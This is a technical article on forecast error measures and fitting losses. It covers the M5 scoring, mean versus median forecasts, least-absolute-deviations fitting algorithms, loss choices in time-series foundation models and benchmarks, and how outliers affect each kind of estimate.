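The accuracy track of M5, held in 2020, used squared error to score forecasts of Walmart's daily unit sales. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains that many of the series had sporadic sales with lots of zeros, which no earlier M competition had included. Absolute error would have favoured methods that forecast close to zero, while the aim was to forecast average sales. This mattered more than it would have in M4 because teams submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 combinations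 of product and store, and the organisers summed them to get the other 12,350 series, up to Walmart's total. If teams had submitted medians, the zeros among them would have gone into every sum.

The measure was the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), the squared-error counterpart of MASE. The forecast that minimises it is close to the mean but not equal to it, because the organisers took a root for each series over a 28-day window and then averaged the roots. Taking a root shrinks large values more than small ones, so windows with large errors have less influence, and in skewed series those tend to be the windows with high sales. For a product that averages 0.5 sales a day, the best constant forecast under this score is about 0.48. If the window were one day, the root of the squared error would be the absolute error, and the best forecast for this product would be zero.

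Rounding a mean forecast to a whole number also raises its expected squared error. For the product selling 0.5 units a day, rounding to zero or one raises it by half. Kolassa notes in his M5 commentary that the second-place team submitted only whole numbers and had a lower MSE than a simple exponential-smoothing benchmark on just 6.7% of the series. The team could still finish second because the score gave more weight to series with high sales value and counted every level of aggregation equally, and rounding errors matter much less at the higher levels.

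According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, M5 still asked for the median, along with four prediction intervals, in a parallel track on the same series. *Error measures* reports that the organisers scored this track with a scaled pinball loss. This was close to what Kolassa had asked for after M4, and each summary now had a suitable loss.

### Training on one loss and scoring on another

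A statistical model learns to forecast the value that minimizes its training loss, so that loss has to match the score used in evaluation. Rostami-Tabar pairs training on MSE with scoring by MSE, RMSE or RMSSE, and training on MAE with scoring by MAE or MASE.

A constructed example shows how much a mismatch can hide. Suppose a bakery's daily sales are lognormal with $\sigma = 1$, and half of its days are busy and half quiet. On busy days the median is 135 loaves and the mean 223; on quiet days they are 74 and 122. One model knows which kind of day is coming and another does not. Train each of them once on squared error and once on absolute error, with enough data to learn its target exactly, and the expected errors in loaves are these:

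| Model | Training loss | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the kind of day | Squared error | 132 | 235 |
| Knows the kind of day | Absolute error | 118 | 246 |
| Does not know | Squared error | 137 | 241 |
| Does not know | Absolute error | 121 | 251 |

For a given training loss, the model that uses the kind of day as an input always does better, but matching the training loss to the metric matters more than including that input. The model without the input, trained on absolute error, has an MAE of 121, compared with 132 for the model with the input trained on squared error. An analyst who compared only those two would conclude that knowing whether a day is busy makes forecasts worse. By RMSE, the model without the input trained on squared error beats the model with it trained on absolute error. A researcher who trains a new method on absolute error, leaves its rivals on squared error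 and reports the MAE therefore gives the new method an advantage that comes from the training loss, not the method.

Mismatches also arise when choosing between finished models. According to R-bloggers, selecting by an error measure has the same effect as fitting by it. If a team fits ten models by squared error and keeps the one with the lowest MAE, it gets the model whose forecasts lie nearest the median, perhaps because that model is biased low. Forecasters can also use this effect deliberately. Petropoulos and Makridakis credit the winners of M4's weekly series, Sarah Darin and Eric Stellwagen, with choosing a performance indicator that matched the competition's error measure and reviewing doubtful forecasts by hand.

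Retraining is not always necessary. If a model produces a whole predictive distribution, the forecaster can report its mean for squared error and its median for absolute error. In the bakery example, the forecaster can convert a median to a mean by multiplying it by the lognormal mean-to-median ratio, which is 1.65 at $\sigma = 1$, although a wrong estimate of $\sigma$ then affects every converted forecast.

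### Which number recent benchmarks use

The same question arises for large models pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones. *fev-bench* (2025) tests such models on 100 tasks. It scores point forecasts by MASE, whose best forecast is the median, and predictive distributions by the scaled quantile loss, which applies a pinball loss to the nine quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9, including the median. Its supplement adds the weighted absolute percentage error and the weighted quantile loss, which use the same kinds of error scaled by the volume of the data. *TimeRSI* (2026) reports all four measures, computing the weighted absolute percentage error from the point forecast and the weighted quantile loss from the quantiles.

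None of the four uses squared error, so the benchmark doesn't reward forecasting the mean. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its model ranked sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench, behind TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. A retailer can use such a ranking to find a model with good medians and quantiles for stocking, but the ranking is a weaker guide to which model gives the best mean forecasts for budgeting.

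Studies that do report both kinds of error often feed them the same number:

- *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) computes the MSE, the RMSE and the MAE from the predicted median. The median suits the MAE but not the other two.
- *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) computes MASE and RMSSE from the mean prediction. The mean suits RMSSE but not MASE.
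- *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods, mainly uses MASE, with RMSSE beside it, and applies both formulas to one point forecast.

Scoring the same point forecast with both absolute and squared measures does little harm if the predictive distributions are close to symmetric. For skewed series, using the median as the forecast gives a worse RMSE than the model could achieve, and using the mean gives a worse MASE. Scoring the median with absolute measures and the mean with squared ones would remove the problem, and models that already output a distribution need no further training to provide both.

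### Two checks on forecasts already in use

Many organisations inherit forecasts without knowing which loss produced them. Past forecasts and outcomes usually reveal it.

If the forecasts are medians, about half of the outcomes should lie above them. *Error measures* describes a chi-squared test for prediction intervals that also works here. With 100 forecasts, the expected counts are 50 outcomes above and 50 below. If 60 lie above and 40 below, the statistic is $(60-50)^2/50 + (40-50)^2/50 = 4$, just over the critical value of 3.84, so the forecasts are probably not medians. With 59 above and 41 below, the statistic is 3.24, and the difference could be due to chance. If the forecasts were means of a lognormal quantity with $\sigma = 1$, only about 31 of the 100 outcomes would lie above them, giving a statistic of 14.4.

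With counts, many outcomes equal the forecast exactly, so the check should require only that no more than half of the outcomes lie above the forecast and no more than half below. For a product that sells 0.5 units a day, the median forecast of zero passes, since 39% of outcomes lie above it, 61% equal it and none lie below. The check is also worth repeating by season or weekday, because forecasts that are too low every December and too high every July can still pass over the whole year.

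The other check is on the total. Adding up median forecasts of right-skewed quantities, such as sales, gives a total that is too low period after period. *Error measures* recommends tracking bias by dividing the running sum of errors, forecast minus outcome, by the MAE. Its rule of thumb is to suspect bias when this tracking signal is consistently outside ±4. If every forecast is zero, each error is minus the sales, so the signal is exactly $-n$ after $n$ periods and passes −4 in the fifth. If the forecasts are medians of the lognormal quantity with $\sigma=1$, the signal falls by about 0.58 per period on average and takes about seven periods to pass −4.

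A single reading outside the threshold can be a false alarm. Even when forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent and bell-shaped, the running sum of errors wanders, and after ten periods about three signals in ten will be outside ±4. Using medians as means makes the sum drift steadily in one direction, and this drift is easier to tell from chance over a longer record.

A total can also be too low for other reasons, such as growth that the model missed, so the two checks are most useful together. Missed growth pushes more than half of the outcomes above the individual forecasts. If about half of the outcomes are above the individual forecasts but the total is still persistently too low, the forecasts are probably good medians used as means.

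## Fitting a forecasting model by least absolute deviations

Under absolute error, the best constant forecast for past data is the median of the past outcomes, but most models have several parameters to fit at once. A regression, for example, might forecast sales as an intercept plus each input, such as the week number or the temperature, times its own coefficient. Least absolute deviations (LAD) picks the intercept and coefficients that minimize the sum of absolute errors on past data.

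Least squares has a formula for the coefficients. The slope of a squared error is linear in them, so setting all the slopes to zero gives ordinary linear equations. The slope of an absolute error depends only on which side of the forecast the outcome lies, so setting the slopes to zero gives a condition on the counts of outcomes above and below the forecast, with no equations to solve. Volz, Storath and Weinmann (2025) note in *Fast and Exact Least Absolute Deviations Line Fitting via Piecewise Affine Lower-Bounding* that the LAD fit has no closed-form expression, so software has to search for it.

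### Absolute errors as a linear programme

Barrodale (2020), in *Computing L1 Straight-Line Fits to Data (Part 1)*, fits a line to five points, which can stand for a product that sells 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2 units in weeks 1 to 5. The model forecasts sales in week $t$ as $a + bt$. The trick is to split each week's error into two parts that are never negative: $u_t$, the amount by which sales exceed the line, and $v_t$, the amount by which they fall short of it. The problem becomes

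$$\min_{a,b,u,v} \sum_t (u_t + v_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_t = a + b t + u_t - v_t, \quad u_t, v_t \ge 0.$$

If the line is at 3 and sales are 2, then $u=0$ and $v=1$ satisfy the equation, and so do $u=4$ and $v=5$. The second pair adds up to 9 instead of 1, and subtracting 4 from both parts keeps the equation true. Minimising the sum therefore makes at least one part of each pair zero, so the sum equals the absolute error. The problem is a linear programme, which minimises a linear objective subject to linear equations and inequalities. More inputs add terms to the equation, and weights multiply each pair's sum in the objective. Multiplying each $u$ by $\alpha$ and each $v$ by $1-\alpha$ instead turns the objective into the pinball loss.

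The best line for the five weeks is $0.5 + 0.5t$, with a total error of 2. A list of multipliers, one per week, proves that no line does better:

| Week | Sales | Line | Error | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.0 | −1 | −1 |

The multipliers add up to zero, and so do their products with the week numbers (−2 + 3 + 4 − 5 = 0). If we multiply any line's five errors by these numbers and add the results, the intercept and slope cancel, so the sum is the same for every line, −1 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 2. Since no multiplier is larger than 1 in size, the line's total absolute error is at least 2. Solvers can find the multipliers instead of the line by solving the dual problem. Volz and colleagues gave general-purpose solvers the dual because it tends to run faster.

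### Why a best line passes through two of the points

The line $0.5 + 0.5t$ fits weeks 1 and 3 exactly, and it is typical for a best line to pass through two points. If a line touches none of the points, sliding it upwards changes the total error at a constant rate, the number of points below the line minus the number above, until the line reaches a point. Sliding it downwards changes the total at the opposite rate, so the line can slide to a point in at least one direction without increasing the total error. Keeping the line on that point and changing its slope also changes the total at a constant rate until the line meets another point, so again one direction does not increase the total. Some best line therefore passes through at least two points. With $k$ coefficients and no redundant inputs, the same argument gives a best fit through at least $k$ points.

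If the model has an intercept, the numbers of points above and below a least-absolute-deviations fit differ by at most the number of points on it. The model therefore passes the half-above, half-below check on its own training data even when it forecasts badly, so the check is informative only on later data.

The best line need not be unique. Barrodale finds that $0.75 + 0.25t$, which passes through weeks 1 and 5, also has a total error of 2. So does every line between the two, including the least-squares line, $0.6 + 0.4t$. These lines fit the past equally well, but their forecasts for week 6 differ. The first line gives 3.5 units, Barrodale's second line gives 2.25, and the least-squares line gives 3. Such ties are common in short, evenly spaced series and rare in long ones. According to Barrodale, the best line is always unique for evenly spaced series of 6, 10, 14, ... points. A forecaster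 with a dozen observations should check for ties before extrapolating.

### Searching for the fit

Since some best fit passes through $k$ points, one could try every set of $k$ points and keep the best fit. Fitting a straight line to four points requires trying six sets, but fitting five coefficients to 100 weeks of data requires trying about 75 million. UNSW's *L1 Norm*, a set of notes on fitting measurements, calls this approach very inefficient.

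The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 for linear programmes in general, moves from one such set to a better one until no exchange helps. Barrodale and Frank Roberts adapted it to absolute errors in 1971. On the five weeks, their algorithm starts with a forecast of zero every week, for a total error of 9. It then raises the slope, keeping the intercept at zero. The line meets the sales of week 5 at a slope of 0.4 (total error 3), week 2 at 0.5 (2.5), week 3 at 0.67 (2.33) and week 4 at 0.75 (2.75). A standard simplex step would stop at the first of these points. Barrodale and Roberts let the line pass points while the total error keeps falling, so one step takes the slope to 0.67. The next step rotates the line about week 3's point to reach $0.5 + 0.5t$. NAG, a publisher of numerical software, says that passing points this way makes the algorithm substantially more efficient.

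The first step stops at a slope equal to a weighted median of the ratios $y_t/t$, with weights $t$. Choosing every step by a weighted median is quick, but Barrodale warns that it can make the search cycle, so a program needs the original rule as a fallback.

Interior-point methods move through the middle of the region of allowed solutions rather than along its edges, as the simplex method does. They add a penalty that rises steeply near the edges and shrink it as they go. Each step amounts to a weighted least-squares fit, and the number of steps grows slowly with the amount of data, so these methods are well suited to large problems. The R package quantreg uses the Barrodale–Roberts algorithm for smaller data sets and has an interior-point method for those with more than 5,000 points.

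Volz and colleagues timed solvers on simulated data and on 645 temperature series, the longest with almost two million readings. The running time of Barrodale–Roberts grew roughly with the square of the number of points. Clarabel, a general interior-point solver, scaled better on the simulated data but failed on 617 of the temperature series with its default settings. Their method searches over the slope alone, because for any slope $b$ the best intercept is the median of $y_t - bt$. It fits a line to a million points in under a second, but it handles only one input.

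### One step of reweighting

Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) needs only a least-squares routine. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) derives it from the identity $|r| = r^2/|r|$. An absolute error is a squared error with weight $1/|r|$, so the method fits by least squares, computes the weights from the errors, refits with those weights, and repeats.

A bakery sold 10, 12, 15, 20 and 38 loaves on five Saturdays. To find its best constant forecast by least absolute deviations, it can start from the least-squares answer, the mean of 19.

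| Loaves | Distance from 19 | Weight | Weight × loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.143 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.250 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.000 | 20.00 |
| 38 | 19 | 0.053 | 2.00 |
| Total | | 1.557 | 28.58 |

The new forecast is the weighted mean, 28.58/1.557 = 18.36. Further steps give 17.55, 16.69, 15.92, 15.37 and 15.08, which approach the median of 15. Progress is slow at first because 20 is near the starting point and receives 64% of the weight.

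If the start had been exactly 20, that Saturday's weight would have been infinite and the forecast would have stayed at 20, with a total error of 41 instead of 36. Programs avoid dividing by zero by setting a small minimum distance, which makes the result approximate. *Improved Convergence for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares* (2019) proves a limit on the number of steps a modified version needs, but common software may not use that version. The Python package statsmodels fits quantile regressions by IRLS, and Volz and colleagues found that it failed to converge on 119 of 32,100 simulated data sets and 10 of the 645 temperature series. On about a quarter of the temperature series, it either gave no answer or had a total error more than 30% above the best. For a regression with a few thousand rows, an exact solver is fast enough that there is little reason to accept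 these problems.

### Models that learn from gradients

A linear programme can't fit neural networks or boosted trees, because they have too many parameters and their forecasts are not linear in those parameters. Training instead takes small steps, each based on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast. For squared error, the gradient is twice the gap between forecast and outcome, so the steps shrink as the forecast improves. For absolute error, the gradient is +1 if the forecast is too high and −1 if it is too low.

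Suppose a program adjusts the loaf forecast by ten times the average gradient. At 18 loaves, three outcomes lie below the forecast and two above, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the forecast falls by 2, to 16. The next step takes it to 14, where two outcomes lie below and three above, and it then alternates between 16 and 14. The usual remedy is to reduce the step size during training.

Absolute error poses a further difficulty for boosted trees. Each tree sorts the past cases into groups, called leaves, and adds one correction to the forecasts in each leaf. Libraries such as XGBoost calculate the correction by dividing the gradient by the second derivative, which for absolute error is zero wherever it exists. The classic solution, used by the Python library scikit-learn, first fits each tree to the negative gradient, which here is the sign of each error. Parr and Howard point out in a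 tutorial on boosting that such a tree has no information about the distance to the target. The program then replaces each leaf's correction with the median error of its cases. If the five Saturdays fall in one leaf and the current forecast is 25, the average sign is −0.6, which would lower the forecast by less than a loaf. The median error is −10, which lowers it to 15.

Medians are awkward to compute when the data are spread over several machines. Earlier versions of XGBoost averaged the medians from each machine, and according to the documentation the result might not be optimal. For example, if one machine holds errors of 1, 2 and 3 and another holds 10, 20 and 90, the average of the two medians is 11, but any median of all six errors lies between 3 and 10.

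According to XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release* (2026), the library stopped searching for leaf values in this way in August 2026 and now uses a smooth approximation to the absolute error. Smoothing is the common fix elsewhere too. Huber's loss, best known as a defence against outliers, is quadratic for errors $r$ of size up to a threshold $\delta$ and linear beyond it. The pseudo-Huber loss, $\delta^2\bigl(\sqrt{1+(r/\delta)^2}-1\bigr)$, changes gradually from quadratic to linear and has a positive second derivative everywhere.

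The fit can suffer if $\delta$ is too small or too large. The second derivative of the pseudo-Huber loss is 1 at zero error but about 0.001 at an error of $10\delta$. A contributor to the XGBoost discussion *Poor out-of-sample accuracy with reg:absoluteerror* on GitHub reported that such tiny values limited the step size. XGBoost sets $\delta$ to 1 by default, which is far too small for sales in the thousands. If $\delta$ is too large, the fit moves from the median towards the mean. Under Huber's loss, the best constant forecast for the five Saturdays is 15 loaves at $\delta=1$, 15.67 at $\delta=5$, and the mean, 19, at $\delta=20$.

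### How precise the fitted median is

A model estimates the median from a limited sample, and the estimate varies from sample to sample. For $n$ independent observations from a distribution with density $f$ and median $m$, the variance of the sample median is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\,n\,f(m)^2}.$$

The formula can be explained by counting the observations below the true median. On average there are $n/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, as for heads in $n$ coin tosses. The sample median is therefore typically about $\sqrt{n}/2$ observations away from the true one. Neighbouring observations near the median are about $1/(n f(m))$ apart, so the typical error is about $1/(2\sqrt{n}\,f(m))$. Squaring this gives the formula.

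The variance of the sample mean is $\sigma^2/n$. For normally distributed data the density at the median is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the median's variance is $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$. The median's efficiency, the mean's variance divided by the median's, is then $2/\pi$, or about 64%, so the median of 100 observations is about as precise as the mean of 64. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. With scale $b$, its density at the median is $1/(2b)$, so the median's variance is $b^2/n$ and the mean's is $2b^2/n$, an efficiency of 200%. The same ratios hold for regression coefficients, provided the errors have the same distribution at every value of the inputs.

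These ratios matter when the distribution is symmetric, because the mean and the median are then equal and the forecaster can estimate them with either the sample mean or the sample median. If errors look normal, fitting by least squares is better even when the forecasts will be scored by MAE, but the gain is modest. With 50 normal observations, estimating the centre adds 2% to the variance of the forecast error if the forecaster uses the mean and 3.1% if the forecaster uses the median. For skewed data the two estimate different quantities, so efficiency alone does not determine which to use.

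The formula also implies that the sample median is unreliable when few observations lie near the median. If half of all days are quiet and half are busy, with little in between, $f(m)$ is close to zero and the sample median can jump from one group to the other. Adding an input for the kind of day removes the problem.

### Fitting on a logarithmic scale

Forecasters often model the logarithm of sales, because growth and seasonal swings tend to be proportional to the level, and then take the exponential of the forecast. The exponential of the median of log sales is the median of sales. The same holds for every other quantile, because an increasing function keeps outcomes in order.

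The log transformation does not preserve the mean, because $e^{\mathbb{E}[\log Y]}$ is below $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ unless $Y$ is certain. A forecaster who fits the logarithms by least squares and takes the exponential therefore gets a forecast that is too low for the mean. That forecast is the median of $Y$ if the errors on the log scale are symmetric.

To recover the mean, the forecaster can multiply the back-transformed forecast by the average exponential of the past errors on the log scale. If those errors were −0.7, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, their exponentials average 1.089, so a forecast of 100 loaves becomes 108.9. The lognormal correction $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ gives 109.4, using the same errors' variance of 0.18. The averaging method does not assume that the errors are normally distributed, but a single large error can dominate the average.

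LAD on logarithms and LAD on the original scale target the same median but give different fits. On the log scale, a 10% error counts the same on a slow day as on a busy one, while on the original scale busy days dominate the fit. The two fits approach each other only if the model's functional form is correct.

### What pre-trained models learn and return

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, surveyed the training losses of pre-trained forecasting models, which users apply to new series without refitting. Fifteen of them have a disclosed forecasting loss:

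| Training loss | Models | What the output gives |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | TimesFM (the 2024 version), TTM, Timer, Time-MoE | The mean |
| Quantile (pinball) loss | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, Kairos, YingLong, FlowState | The median and the other trained quantiles |
| Likelihood, cross-entropy or flow matching | Moirai, Lag-Llama, Toto, Chronos, Sundial | A whole distribution, from which users can compute either |

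The largest group of models is trained on the quantile loss, and newer models have continued this practice. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), an overview, describes minimising this loss as the usual way to get probabilistic forecasts. Developers average the loss, also called the pinball loss, over a set of quantile levels. *FlowState* (2025) uses nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) also uses nine. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) uses 21, from 0.01 to 0.99, and *FlexCast* (2026) uses 99.

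Chronos-2 relies on the fact that increasing transformations, such as the logarithm, preserve quantiles. It standardises each series, applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values, and learns quantiles on that scale. It then maps each quantile back with the hyperbolic sine and reverses the standardisation. Doing the same with a mean learned on that scale would not generally give the mean on the original scale. Suppose a series has a past mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the transformed outcome is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Mapping the transformed mean of 1 back gives 123.5, but the true mean is 136.3.

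Models differ in which number they report as the point forecast. *QiYao-I* (2026) trains on quantiles through the same transformation and returns the median. *FlexCast* returns a triangularly weighted combination of its quantiles and scores it by both MSE and MAE. If the weights peak at the median and fall linearly to zero at either end, the result for a lognormal quantity with $\sigma=1$ is 1.20, which lies between the median of 1 and the mean of 1.65 and so minimises neither expected absolute error nor expected squared error. The evaluation in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) treats the point prediction of any model without quantiles as its median, which penalises models trained on squared error when the data are skewed.

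A user who needs a mean for a budget can compute one from the quantiles, but only if the quantiles extend far enough into the tails. For the same lognormal quantity, the plain average of nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 is 1.33, about a fifth too low, because it leaves out the rare large outcomes above the 0.9 quantile. With Chronos-2's 21 levels, weighting each quantile by the share of probability around it gives 1.64, close to the true mean.

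Wan and colleagues also found that none of the eighteen training objectives they could trace contains a term that depends on two series together. Some models use one series to help forecast another, and the synthetic training data for Chronos-2 include groups in which some series are sums of others. But Chronos-2's loss still scores each series separately, so training doesn't penalise forecasts for two shops that don't add up to the forecast for their combined sales. If the sales are skewed, even the exact medians usually wouldn't add up.

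## How outliers move each kind of forecast

Suppose a bakery sold 10, 12, 13, 15 and 16 rye loaves on five weekdays. The mean is 13.2 and the median is 13, so either would serve as a forecast for the next weekday. An outlier, a value far from the rest of the data, can make the two differ widely. The table shows the effect of changing the last value from 16 to 60 and then to 600.

| Last value | Mean | Median |
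|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.2 | 13 |
| 60 | 22 | 13 |
| 600 | 130 | 13 |

Each loaf added to the last value raises the mean by 0.2 loaves, without limit, but the median stays between 12 and 13 whatever the last value is. The median is more sensitive than the mean to changes near the middle of the data. If the original 13 had been 14, the median would have risen by one loaf and the mean by 0.2.

### Influence function and breakdown point

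The influence function measures the effect of a little contamination at a single point. Take a distribution $F$, move a small share $\varepsilon$ of its probability to the value $z$, and divide the change in the summary $T$ by $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{IF}(z) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\bigl((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_z\bigr) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\delta_z$ is the distribution with all its probability at $z$. The mean changes from $\mu$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon z$, so its influence function is $z-\mu$, which is unbounded in $z$.

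For the median $m$, suppose $z$ is above it. The new median $x$ satisfies $(1-\varepsilon)F(x) = 1/2$, so $F(x)$ is about $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$. Near the median, $F$ rises by about $f(m)$ per unit, so the median moves up by about $\varepsilon/(2f(m))$. With the mirror case included, the influence function is

$$\frac{\text{sign}(z-m)}{2f(m)},$$

which has the same size however far away $z$ is. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is 1.25$\sigma$. If 1% of the data lie ten standard deviations above the centre, they raise the mean by 0.1$\sigma$ and the median by about 0.013$\sigma$.

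Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, define the breakdown point of an estimate as the smallest proportion of observations that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero in long series. For the median of the five loaf counts, three values must be replaced, and in long series the proportion approaches one half. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that no estimate of location that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above one half.

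Other quantiles are less robust to outliers than the median. If slightly more than a tenth of the values are wildly high, the 0.9 quantile is wildly high too, so its breakdown point is only 10%. A shop that stocks to a high quantile therefore doesn't get the median's robustness, even though both forecasts come from linear losses.

### Huber's loss between the two

Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, introduced estimators that lie between the sample mean and the sample median. They minimise Huber's loss, whose full formula is

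$$\rho_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta,\\ \delta|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |r| > \delta.\end{cases}$$

In absolute value, the slope of the Huber loss equals the error up to $\delta$ and stays at $\delta$ for larger errors, which limits how far a single error can move the forecast.

A common choice for the threshold $\delta$ is 1.345 times the standard deviation of the errors, estimated in a way that outliers can't inflate. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe such an estimate, the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation of normal data. For the loaves with a last value of 60, the distances from 13 are 3, 1, 0, 2 and 47. Their median is 2, so the MAD is 2.97 and $\delta$ is about 4. The best forecast makes the capped errors sum to zero:

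$$(10-x)+(12-x)+(13-x)+(15-x)+4 = 0,$$

which gives 13.5. This is the ordinary mean of the series with 17.5 in place of 60, and it is the same if the last value is 600. With the original 16, every error is below the threshold and the forecast is the mean, 13.2.

TU Berlin's *Robust Estimation* gives Huber's estimator with a threshold of 1.345 an efficiency of 95% under normal errors, compared with 64% for the median. About 82.1% of normal errors lie within 1.345 standard deviations, and the average square of the capped errors is 0.710$\sigma^2$. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is therefore $0.710/0.821^2 = 1.053$ times that of the mean, and $1/1.053$ is 95%. According to lecture slides from ETH Zurich, Huber's estimator is the best compromise between efficiency and a bounded influence function when the data are normal. Wang and colleagues use losses of this kind in reconciliation,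 where one bad base forecast can disturb the other series in a hierarchy.

If sales are skewed to the right, the Huber forecast usually lies between the median and the mean, so it is still too low for a budget.

### Outliers among the inputs

Least absolute deviations (LAD) regression is robust to outliers in the outcome. For the product that sold 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2 units in weeks 1 to 5, $0.5 + 0.5t$ was a best LAD line. If week 4 sales had been 30 instead of 3, the same line would still be a best fit, because that point was already above it. The LAD forecast for week 6 would stay at 3.5 units, while the least-squares forecast would rise from 3 to 16.5.

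A single outlying input can move a least-absolute-deviations (LAD) line a long way. Suppose a shop sells 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units on days with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 coach parties, and a clerk types 50 instead of 5 for the last day's count. The LAD line then passes through the mistyped point and rises by 0.625 units per party instead of 10. It forecasts 21.9 units instead of 50 for a day with five parties. Least squares forecasts 26.1, which is hardly better.

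The LAD line passes through the mistyped point because its input is far from the others. If the line pivots on the third day's point, each unit of slope changes the error at the mistyped point by 47 but the errors on the other days by only 4 in total. *Section 18 M-Estimators*, a chapter of lecture notes on regression, confirms that the LAD line passes through any point whose input is far enough from the rest. Slides from ETH Zurich accordingly give LAD and Huber regression a breakdown point of zero for errors in the inputs.

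Rousseeuw and Hubert call points with unusual inputs leverage points, and some of them are useful. If 50 coach parties really had come and the shop had sold 500 units, that point would have fixed the slope more precisely than any other. For harmful leverage points, they recommend methods such as least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of only the smallest squared errors, for example the smaller half. In their data on 47 stars, four giant stars make the least-squares line slope downwards, while least trimmed squares fits the upward line that most of the stars follow.

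### When yesterday's outcome is today's input

An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own past values, so a wrong value enters the fit once as an outcome and again as an input. Suppose a bakery's sales were above their usual level by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 loaves on five successive days. Each excess is half of the one before, so the model $y_t = \phi y_{t-1}$ fits perfectly with $\phi = 0.5$. Now suppose a clerk records 40 instead of 4:

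| Input (day before) | Outcome (same day) | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 8 | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The LAD estimate of $\phi$ is the weighted median of the ratios, with the inputs as weights. The wrong value does no harm as an outcome, because its ratio of 5 has a weight of only 8. As an input, it has 40 of the total weight of 66, so the estimate falls to 0.05. Least squares gives 0.28, which is closer to the truth. The unweighted median of the ratios is still 0.5. *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) found that estimators built on ratios of consecutive values were highly resistant to isolated outliers in simulated series.

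If the jump to 40 had been real and the excess had then faded to 20 and 10, every later pair would have had the ratio 0.5, and the outlier would have made the estimate more precise. The outliers that harm the estimate are additive ones, which change one recorded value and leave the rest of the series unchanged.

Kucukemiroglu and Ord (1985), in *The Impact of Extreme Observations on Simple Forecasting Methods*, simulated first-order autoregressive models and concluded that least absolute deviations (LAD) does not deal successfully with additive outliers. Outliers can also do large damage to conventional fitting. *Robust estimation for ARMA models* (2009) simulated a model with $\phi=0.5$ and fitted it by maximum likelihood, which for normal errors is close to least squares. The mean squared error of the estimate of $\phi$ was 0.0036 without outliers and 0.189 when every tenth value was an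 outlier of size 6. The latter is a typical error of 0.43 in a coefficient of 0.5.

An outlier in the latest observation distorts the forecast even if the coefficients are right. With $\phi = 0.5$, a last value wrongly recorded as 40 loaves above the usual level leads to a forecast 20 loaves above it. No choice of fitting loss prevents this, because the error is in the data that the model forecasts from.

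### Absolute-error fitting in tests

Exponential smoothing, a standard business forecasting method, moves its forecast a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation. Dielman (2006), in *Choosing Smoothing Parameters For Exponential Smoothing*, compared choosing $\alpha$ to minimise the sum of absolute errors on past data with choosing it to minimise the sum of squared errors. For each setting, Dielman simulated 10,000 series for which exponential smoothing is optimal if $\alpha$ is right, and forecast one period ahead. The table gives the MAE for series of 30 observations with a true $\alpha$ of 0.5. In the contaminated series, a quarter of the random errors come from a distribution with ten times the standard deviation of the rest.

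| Random errors | Fitted by absolute errors | Fitted by squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Contaminated at random times | 2.64 | 2.80 |
| Contaminated in the first quarter of the series | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Contaminated in the last quarter of the series | 8.26 | 8.34 |
| Cauchy | 5.22 | 7.77 |

Using absolute errors barely reduced accuracy on clean data and improved it by up to 6% on contaminated data. The large gain for the Cauchy distribution is less reliable than it looks, because the distribution's tails are so heavy that its expected absolute error is infinite and a few enormous draws dominate the averages. With 20 observations instead of 30, the figures were 22.45 and 23.53.

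Dielman also tried both criteria on the 1,001 real series of the first M competition, with mixed results. For forecasts one to six periods ahead, simple smoothing had a mean percentage error of 17.5 when fitted by absolute error and 17.7 when fitted by squared error. For Brown's method, which adds a trend, the errors were 20.7 and 19.9.

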